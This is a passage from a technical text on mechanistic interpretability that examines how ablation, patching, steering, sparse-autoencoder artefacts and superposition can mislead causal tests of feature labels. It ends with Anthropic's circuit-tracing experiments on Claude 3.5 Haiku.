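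This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the average response. But each point averages hundreds of statements, and components that switched on at different strengths for different statements could also produce a nearly straight line. The main experiments also cover only one task. In Pythia-410M, backup and released opposition seem to occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The backup heads responded more strongly, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped doing so.

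### Reading an ablation that changes nothing

An ablation can badly understate what a feature does, which matters more to someone testing a label than which mechanism is responsible. In the puzzle-solving network described earlier, for example, removing the directions that probes had learned did little harm. The network may not have used those directions, or it may have had another source for the same information. The result for BERT's phrase boundaries is safer to interpret, because Elazar and colleagues removed them just before the word-prediction layer, where few later steps could have compensated.

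One remedy is to look for backups after removing the components already known to matter. Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining attention head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying GPT-2's documented backups, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ablation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups, so the method depends on knowing the main components first. In tests covering other mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

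Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that repair will hide important components. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones tend to stand out even when an ablation understates their effects. This argument applies less well to a single latent with a modest effect.

A feature can also affect a later feature without affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with another of Hall's examples. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. So it can be worth measuring a feature's effect on later features. Mueller did this in Pythia-70M for a latent that helps to continue sequences such as "1, 2, 3". That latent depended on a chain of earlier latents that responded to particular numbers, then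 to lists of numbers, then to increasing sequences. An earlier analysis that kept only latents that affected the model's final answer had missed this chain.

### States that no text produces

Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can also strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 5 on its false counterpart, so the value that favours neither is 4. Zero is on the same side of 4 as the value for "true", but four times as far away. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, zeroing the neuron therefore makes the signal for "true" four times as strong. They found that setting a neuron to zero or to its average is an intervention of a different strength for every pair of statements. This is less of a problem for SAE latents because they are normally zero when inactive.

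An average of natural activations can also be unnatural. If the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average can be the centre, which no input produces. Patching can create an unnatural state even when every value comes from a real input. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, which includes the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Patching the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.4 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

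*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exhaustive patching of this kind produces unnatural activations for almost any shape that natural activations might form. The paper also tests three common methods and finds that all of them move activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a map to find directions that, when patched, give the outputs a hypothesis predicts. Steering can move activations much further, and the paper cites work that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

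Leaving the natural range isn't always harmful. If the later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, their output stays the same. The danger is that the edit activates something the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. The score adds up three units, the third of which computes

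$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

from a four-number activation $h$. There are two natural activations in each class, and the average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to the class-B activations gives the last two rows:

| Input | Activation | Third unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
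| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits move the input into class A, but after the first edit the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. The first edit's apparent success therefore provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

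Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, and here this removes the misleading effect. But it also removes the effect in the second case, where the score came from a unit that natural inputs do use, so the check can be too strict. Another approach is to stay within natural states from the start. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares ordinary steering, which moves an activation in a straight line, with steering along the curved surface where natural activations lie. In the circle example, the second method would go around the circle rather than through the middle.

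### The subspace patching illusion

Searching for a direction to patch can create the effect the researcher is looking for. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when a search combines two directions, neither of which carries the concept to the output.

Take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose one of its components has an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model reads it, so it is disconnected. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 on both prompts, so it is dormant. A researcher patches from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run:

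| What the researcher patches | Resulting activation | Push towards "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| The disconnected coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction between them | (0, 1) | 1 |

The last row follows from the formula for patching along a direction $v$ of length 1, where $h_A$ is the activation for the Eiffel Tower and $h_B$ the one for the Colosseum:

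$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1)$$

The two runs differ by $\sqrt2$ along $v$, entirely because of the disconnected coordinate. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$, which raises the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1. The patched direction correlates with the landmark and changes the answer as predicted, but the model doesn't normally get its answer this way. A warning sign is that patching the whole activation doesn't change the answer, while patching one direction within it does.

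Makelov and colleagues argue that this should be common in a transformer's MLP layers, which compute a long list of numbers and then compress it into a shorter one. The compression discards many directions, and these can serve as the disconnected part. In GPT-2's task with Mary and John, DAS found a direction in such a layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, so they don't think patching along directions is hopeless.

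In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop DAS, objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would count some good explanations as illusions. This seems right about the disconnected part. If the two runs also differed along the second coordinate, the model would be using that coordinate, and a search could still return a diagonal direction with a useless part. To reject a direction, one therefore has to show both that it has a disconnected part and that its useful part is dormant. Wu and colleagues also attributed the reported illusions to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, and doubted that such cases are common in practice.

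### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily interventions activate such pathways by building them into four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect the models' ordinary answers. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

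One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly from those pathways. On a grammar task, where GPT-2's own signal was strong, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but much higher in the larger models. So a search optimized only for the right output will often use a shortcut if one exists. However, Liu and Chen designed the shortcuts to be powerful, and the results don't show how often such shortcuts occur naturally.

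For that, they used unmodified models. After each successful intervention, they restricted later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. For standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on activity outside those ranges. The clearest exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, when they prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of its successes on the grammar task then relied on such activity.

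The low figure supports Wu and colleagues, but the test can miss most misleading successes. On planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of them when neurons were pushed outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural. Confining later neurons may also trigger self-repair, which would make the measurement less exact.

The distance between an edited activation and the nearest natural one was a poor guide to whether a success was misleading. On the "he" or "she" task, misleading successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. This matters for a remedy that Grant and colleagues tested, which trains DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the distance without lowering accuracy, but they acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden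 pathways. Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers. On GPT-2, this cut the share of misleading successes on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also prevented DAS from using the real signal, most of its remaining successes on that task were still misleading, so the penalty helps only if there is a genuine mechanism for DAS to find.

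### When the map does the work

An interchange intervention needs a map that links the network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers usually let this map combine activations, since a variable may lie along a direction rather than in particular neurons. They usually require the combination to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the linearity requirement, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, one can map any network to any algorithm.

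A small example shows how a map can do the work that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Suppose a network receives two bits, $p$ and $q$, and outputs 1 if they differ. One layer merely stores the bits, and later layers compare them. A researcher believes that the first of these layers already holds the result of the comparison, $D$, and uses the map

$$\varphi(p, q) = (D, q)$$

This map is reversible, since $D$ and $q$ together determine $p$. On the input $(1, 1)$, $D$ is 0. The researcher replaces it with a 1 from another input, keeps $q = 1$, and reverses the map. The result is $(0, 1)$, so the network outputs 1, as the hypothesis predicts. Every other swap also matches the prediction, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the layer never compared the bits.

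A linear map couldn't have done this, because no linear function takes one value on both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and a different value on both $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Powerful probes raise a similar difficulty, since they may compute a property that the network doesn't. Sutter and colleagues found successful maps for language models with random weights, which can't perform the task. A more complex map can fit the algorithm better, but without the requirement of linearity there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

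Keeping the map linear makes the test somewhat informative again, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Even then, a layer can pass the test for a variable it hasn't computed. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, suppose a layer only stores $a$, $b$ and $c$. With the linear map $(a + b,\ b,\ c)$, this layer would pass the test for holding $a + b$. Copying the sum 9 from $(4, 5, 6)$ into $(1, 2, 3)$ and reversing the map gives $(7, 2, 3)$, and the network outputs 12, as predicted. The later layers do respond to $a + b$, but this layer hasn't added anything.

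Joshi and colleagues describe such cases in terms of identifiability. An experiment cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same results for every intervention it includes. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A different kind of intervention, or the random-network baseline described earlier, could separate the remaining explanations. Testing the map on kinds of input that the search never used also helps, because a flexible map may fit only the examples used to find it.

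A labelled SAE latent is less prone to this problem than a direction found by DAS. The SAE's training fixes the latent's encoder and direction before the experiment, so no one can adjust them to make the experiment succeed. The researcher can still try thousands of latents and report the one that works best, which is a good reason to choose the latent on one set of texts and test it on another.

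## How superposition breaks tests of single features

Because of superposition, even a fixed SAE latent has a direction that overlaps with those of other features. Changing an activation along that direction therefore also changes the values later layers receive along the others. In small examples, one can calculate these side effects exactly.

### Three directions in a plane

Three features can have directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two is then −0.5. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the activation is $h = v_2$, and the readings along the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5.

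Suppose a researcher ablates feature 1 by projecting out its direction, which means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h' = h - (v_1 \cdot h)\,v_1 = v_2 + \tfrac12 v_1$$

The reading for feature 2 is now $1 + \tfrac12 \times (-\tfrac12) = 0.75$. Feature 1 wasn't active, so removing it should have changed nothing, but it cost feature 2 a quarter of its reading. Steering does more damage. Adding one unit of direction 1 lowers the readings for features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each:

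| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Direction 1 projected out | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| One unit of direction 1 added | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A ReLU in the next layer would set the negative readings to zero, which would hide the changes to feature 3 but not the loss to feature 2.

SAE ablation avoids one of these mistakes because it subtracts only the latent's own contribution, and a latent for feature 1 would be at zero here. But suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, so that $h = v_1 + v_2$ and each has a reading of 0.5. Even if the SAE identifies both strengths correctly, subtracting $v_1$ raises the reading for feature 2 from 0.5 to 1. A later layer that reads along direction 2 then gets twice the signal, although the strength of feature 2 hasn't changed.

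Two features can also point in exactly opposite directions, $v$ and $-v$. Projecting out one direction then erases both features, and steering towards one cancels the other. Linear probes also fit such pairs poorly, so a poor fit doesn't show that a feature is absent. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each feature is independently on with probability $p$ and otherwise off, the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU on each side explains a share of $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 95% when $p$ is 0.05.

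Choosing a different edit doesn't avoid the problem. An edit $e$ leaves the reading for feature $j$ unchanged only if $v_j \cdot e = 0$. To leave the readings for features 2 and 3 in the triangle unchanged, $e$ would have to be perpendicular to both directions, and in a plane only the zero vector is. The same holds in $n$ dimensions whenever the other features' directions span the whole space, as they usually do if there are more than $n$ of them. Harding's control condition, that probes for every other property give nearly the same output, then can't hold exactly for linear probes, so every ablation or steering edit is fat-handed to some degree.

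These side effects are arguably not an artefact, because feature 1 has the same influence on its neighbours when the network itself turns it on. Someone who wants to control a model therefore has good reason to count them among the feature's effects, but they don't help to justify its label. If turning up a "reasoning" feature changes the output only because it lowers the reading for some unrelated feature, the change doesn't support the label "reasoning".

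### How overlapping directions arise

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce these arrangements. Their toy network squeezes a list of numbers $x$ into a shorter activation and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

Each number in $x$ represents one feature, and the matching column of $W$ is that feature's direction. The numbers are usually zero, and the training loss weights some more heavily than others.

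With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were rarer. When all five were always active, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlaps cause less error when features are rarer, and when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference without adding error. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

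Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But their results for correlated features matter because researchers most need to separate features that occur together. The toy networks gave such features directions at right angles if there was room. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always occurred together. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, and the overlaps were between features from different sets. If language models do the same, tests of single features could be fairly free of interference from other features that occur in the same texts.

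When the networks had too few dimensions, they placed correlated features side by side. With fewer still, they merged the features into one direction, the sum of the two. A network might merge "reasoning" and the word "wait" in this way. No method could then find a separate direction for reasoning, because there wouldn't be one.

### Side effects in thousands of dimensions

Language models have far more room than a plane. If two directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions are random, their dot product is zero on average, with a variance of $1/n$. Suppose that $k$ other features are active with strength 1. Each adds an independent disturbance to the reading along a given direction, so the variances add up, and the typical size of the total is

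$$\sqrt{k \times \frac1n} = \sqrt{\frac kn}$$

With 2,500 dimensions and 100 active features, interference typically shifts a feature's reading by 0.2. A feature that is off will often read 0.2 or −0.2, and one with a true strength of 1 will often read 0.8 or 1.2. Interference also affects upstream tests, because rewording a text switches many features on and off, which can shift the reading for "reasoning" even if the reasoning stays the same.

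An edit to one feature seems harmless by comparison. Adding one unit of its direction typically shifts each other reading by $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.02. But it shifts all of them at once. Let $N$ be the number of features the network stores. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the overlaps that holds for any arrangement of directions of length 1:

$$\frac1N \sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N}{n} - 1$$

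The left side is the total squared side effect of a one-unit edit, averaged over all the features. For the triangle, this total is exactly at its lower limit of 0.5. With 100,000 features in 2,500 dimensions, the lower limit is 39, so on average the squared side effects add up to at least 39 times the square of the intended change.

Most of these tiny shifts may do nothing, because a neuron with a negative bias stays off when its input is small. But the shifts grow with the strength of steering, and a shift of 0.1 or 0.2 could push some readings past a threshold. Feature directions in real models also aren't random, so an edit may disturb a few related features much more than the average feature. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured in each model.

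*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) provides some direct evidence. When a prompt becomes more specific, some of the latents that were active stop firing, although one would expect them to continue alongside new ones. To test whether overlap could explain this, the researchers added the directions of some latents to the activations. The SAE then failed to detect other latents that had been active before. However, the edits couldn't account for all the losses on real prompts, so overlap seems to be only part of the explanation.

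### Steering one of four known concepts

A more demanding test is to steer one concept and measure what happens to others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran this test on sentences from an artificial grammar, so they knew the value of four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, with positive sentiment and science as its domain.

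The researchers trained four types of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They also controlled how strongly two concepts were correlated in the SAE's training sentences. For example, they could make sentences about science mostly positive without changing the language model.

Observation alone suggested that the SAEs had separated the concepts, because most latents tracked at most one. But each concept involved many latents, and probes for a concept kept improving as they were given more latents, until they had at least ten.

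For the steering test, Mueller and colleagues used gradients to choose the best latent for each value of a concept, such as "positive" or "science". They set that latent to five times its highest observed activation, then used probes on the model's last layer to measure every concept. The target usually rose, but many unrelated concepts changed too. For three of the four SAE types, they report a selectivity score, which is the change in the target divided by the total absolute change in the other concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve combinations of SAE type, model and correlation, and 0.62 in the other. A score of 0.25 means that the unrelated changes added up to four times the intended one, but this total covers several concept values, so a typical unrelated change was smaller than the intended one. A few latents were much more selective than average.

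Raising the correlation between concepts in the SAE's training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to the side effects, so they can't come mainly from SAEs that confused two correlated concepts.

The researchers also steered two latents at once and found that the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They infer that the latents act on separate subspaces, and conclude that separate subspaces don't guarantee independent control. The first inference is doubtful, because effects can also add when directions overlap. In the triangle, adding either direction 1 or direction 2 alone lowers the reading for feature 3 by 0.5, and adding both lowers it by 1.

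Some of the side effects may not come from overlap. If news in the model's original training text was often negative, turning up "news" could lower the sentiment through the model's later computation. That would be a real effect of the "news" feature, not a sign of a fat-handed edit. Steering at five times the highest observed activation may also have produced internal states that no sentence would produce. The experiment is good evidence that a latent which tracks one concept often can't change that concept without changing others, but it is weaker evidence of why.

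### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Researchers often count a feature as found if some latent's direction is close to the feature's. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked whether such latents also respond to the feature. The check requires knowing the true features, so Bal used a toy network like those Elhage and colleagues studied, with 32 features and eight dimensions. After training, the network kept 22 features and dropped the ten least important.

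Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations. A good SAE kept the four largest latents on each input, while a deliberately poor one kept 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the closest direction, presented the feature on its own 500 times, and recorded whether the latent fired. The closest latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features in the poor SAE, compared with 2 in the good SAE.

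Most of the 17 features were probably poor matches for their latents to begin with. The abstract describes all 17 as having passed a standard test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with their latent, but the detailed results mention only one above that level. When Bal retrained the SAEs with more reproducible settings, 18 features in the poor SAE passed the test, and the matching latent never fired for 3 of them. In the good SAE, this again happened for 2 of 22. These smaller numbers are better evidence that a latent can point in nearly the same direction as a feature without detecting it.

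Both failures in the good SAE involved opposite pairs. Features 1 and 8 had almost exactly opposite directions, and the same latent was the closest match for both. It fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, because an SAE latent can't be negative. Ablating it therefore had no effect on feature 8. But when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The same thing happened with five opposite pairs across the two SAEs, where a latent that was useless for monitoring a feature could still steer it.

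Upstream and downstream dependence clearly differ here, but the result is stronger evidence about the direction than about the latent. The SAE would never produce the negative value that steered feature 8. Bal also ignored sign when matching and kept only the closest latent, so another latent pointing the right way may have detected feature 8.

In the only check on a real language model, Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without, and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Seven concepts passed. The matching latent never fired for one of them, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate. A single latent was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could be because the latent mixes several features or because the estimated directions contain errors.

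### Absorption

SAEs also create problems of their own. Suppose that the direction for "starts with S" is at right angles to the one for the word "short". The activation on "sun" is $v_S$, and on "short" it is $v_S + v_{\text{short}}$. An SAE with two latents could represent these in either of two ways:

| | Obvious solution | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent A | $v_S$ | $v_S$ |
| Direction of latent B | $v_{\text{short}}$ | $v_S + v_{\text{short}}$ |
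| Fires on "sun" | A | A |
| Fires on "short" | A and B | B only |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty keeps falling as latent B takes over more of latent A's role, as long as the specific concept occurs at all. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives an example of the gaps this can leave: a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of tokens starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%.

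Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma-2-2B where a latent for words beginning with S was mostly accurate but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead. When the model had to give the word's first letter, zeroing the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score relative to the other letters by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the "short" latent's direction that a probe had linked to the letter S.

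The labels a researcher would naturally give these latents would both be misleading. Ablating the "starts with S" latent on "short" has no effect, so a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter to answer. Ablating the latent labelled "short" removes information about the first letter as well as the word. A "reasoning" latent could have similar gaps, for example if a latent for algebra fired in its place on algebra problems.

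It is uncertain how common absorption is. In a wider survey of SAEs, the average rate reached about 35% and was higher in SAEs with more latents and fewer active at once. But that figure covers only first letters and depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand. Absorption also doesn't require superposition, since the two directions in the example don't overlap.

### Hedging and splitting

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features into one latent. They call this hedging and think the conditions for it almost certainly hold in SAEs for large language models.

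Suppose that "wait" occurs in half of the texts that contain reasoning and nowhere else, that the two directions are at right angles, and that an SAE without bias terms has only one latent for both. The direction that gives the smallest reconstruction error is about

$$0.85\,v_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.53\,v_{\text{wait}}$$

Someone might reasonably label this latent "reasoning". When a text contains reasoning but no "wait", ablating the latent still subtracts about 0.45 units of the "wait" direction. This makes the activation's "wait" component negative, so any change in the output could come from that shift or from removing the reasoning component. A control with random directions wouldn't reveal this problem.

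An SAE that hedges can still describe the network correctly, because the toy networks sometimes merged correlated features themselves. We can't tell from the SAE alone whether the network merged the features or only the SAE did.

Adding more latents reduces hedging but can split one feature among several latents. The latents in a larger SAE may or may not reflect finer distinctions that the network makes. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two features, in which a randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents achieved a better training score than the best possible set of two. In GPT-2, the same researchers found that a yes-or-no property of names, their position in the sentence, involved at least ten latents. Most of these fired on different small groups of prompts with no obvious meaning.

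If ten latents share a feature, removing one may change little. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona and other personas in language models, reports that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was tied to. The researchers chose steering instead because one latent's direction can be enough to produce a behaviour, even if other latents normally contribute to it. Steering avoids the problem of splitting but brings back the side effects of overlapping directions.

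### Different dictionaries for the same network

Hedging and splitting depend on how many latents the researcher chooses, so SAEs of different sizes can divide the same activations differently. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE's dictionary, its full set of directions, contains a network's basic units, which would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Shi and colleagues report that Leask's team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a dictionary for GPT-2. The second SAE explained about 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own latents for each. Many of the original latents therefore look like combinations of simpler ones. But a sparsity penalty can also favour one latent for "red square" over separate latents for "red" and "square", so the result doesn't establish whether the network uses the combinations or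 the simpler latents.

Retraining from a different random start can also change the result. In one comparison, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of an SAE's latents had a counterpart in a second SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That is mostly reassuring, but a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the counterparts could still differ considerably.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied which latents reappear when training is repeated. As Shi and colleagues describe the results, the latents that reappeared carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction, while those that didn't mostly had weak effects and responded to rare surface forms of words. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in each run, as if each run had produced different axes for the same space.

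This limits what a causal test of one latent can establish. If a "reasoning" latent passes every test but has no counterpart in another SAE, the result may reflect how the first SAE happened to divide the activations. Repeating the test on several independently trained SAEs would help, but it would not remove errors they share, such as absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages in all of them.

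### Would a better dictionary be enough?

Many of these failures look like faults in today's SAEs, which suggests that a better dictionary would make single-feature tests reliable. Some mathematical results support this. If only $k$ of $N$ features are active at a time, and the features' directions are known and meet suitable conditions, there are methods that recover every feature's strength exactly. These methods need a number of dimensions that grows only in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$. With a good enough dictionary, a researcher could therefore work out exactly what one feature contributes and subtract only that.

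But the model's next layer only takes weighted sums of the activation and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$ for a single set of weighted sums to recover every possible combination of $k$ active features. This is why the perfect subtraction in the triangle still doubled the reading for feature 2. A better dictionary shows more accurately what researchers have removed, but it can't stop later layers from responding to overlaps in the network itself.

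Removing the overlaps requires changing the network. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions, placed it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. They then gave the model math problems about a person with a common male name, turned off the latent for that name, and added the direction for another name. The intended new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without one, and the model solved the problems about equally well in both cases.

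The improvement is modest. The swap also disturbed the other latents slightly less with the strictest penalty than with no penalty, but it disturbed them more with two milder penalties. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so steady performance on the problems is an easy test to pass. Most importantly, the result shows that training can give a model cleaner features, but not that a better dictionary would find clean features in an existing model.

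### Are single features the right units?

Other researchers doubt that one should look for single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the plane of the circle had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. Usha Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B cover such shapes with many latents, each responding to one region. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit.

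If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, ablating a "Tuesday" latent leaves the latents for neighbouring regions in place, so the model might still answer correctly. The latent would then look unimportant because the test removed only a small piece of the representation.

But the evidence from circles isn't conclusive. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but answers only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and no one tested whether it uses the circles. Shi and colleagues also report a competing explanation by Prieto and others, in which twelve ordinary features, each correlated with its neighbours, form a circle when a network compresses them into a small space. In that case, single features would still be the right units, and the circle would be a product of superposition.

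A model may not have any internal item that corresponds to a given label. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones, where a system behaves as if it knew something that isn't written down anywhere inside it. For example, a chess program may choose a strong move by searching through thousands of positions, without any variable that represents the reason for the move. A language model's reasoning could work the same way. If so, the lack of a good "reasoning" latent would not be a flaw in the SAE, and it would be better to study the steps of the model's computation than its features.

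Finding absorption and splitting in a language model's SAE doesn't show which of these views is right, because both occur even in artificial data made entirely of single directions. Under either view, though, they make a single latent a poor default unit for a causal test. Testing a group of latents, or the subspace they span, handles both splitting and circular features. It also fits the finding that subspaces can be more stable than the latents in them.

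Editing a larger group of latents removes more directions and so disturbs more other features. A researcher who searches freely for the best group or subspace also risks creating the kind of illusion that affects searches for a patching direction. As with single latents, it helps to test the group on fresh texts and compare it with equally active groups of the same size. Probes for the most plausible rival concepts, such as the word "wait", should then show how far the edit moved each of them. If the whole group passes and each member fails on its own, the evidence supports the label "reasoning" for the group but not for any latent in it.

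## Causal tests of features in large commercial models

Some of the most detailed tests of feature groups come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, answered particular prompts. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP layers and worked out which features promote which others on a given prompt. They then grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups. The resulting diagram describes the stand-in rather than Haiku, so they tested it by changing the same features in Haiku.

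### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram suggested that "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. These differences serve as a control, because general damage to the model wouldn't produce a different error for each group that matches the group's concept.

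They also ran a prompt about Oakland and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" group on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" group instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps, where the inserted features didn't represent a US state, required activating those features more strongly.

The label "California" predicted the exact answer, which is much better downstream evidence than a change in the output alone. But "Sacramento" was also the answer on the Oakland prompt, so the swap would have had the same result if the features represented that answer rather than the state. A better test would insert the "California" features into a prompt asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The model should then say "Los Angeles" if the features represent the state, or "Sacramento" if they represent the earlier answer.

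One of the inhibition results counts against the second possibility. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" left the "Texas" group largely unchanged, but it should have changed the group if the group held the answer, since the answer depends on the question. However, the method blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are bound to respond as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is trivial, and give most weight to the effects on the model's answers.

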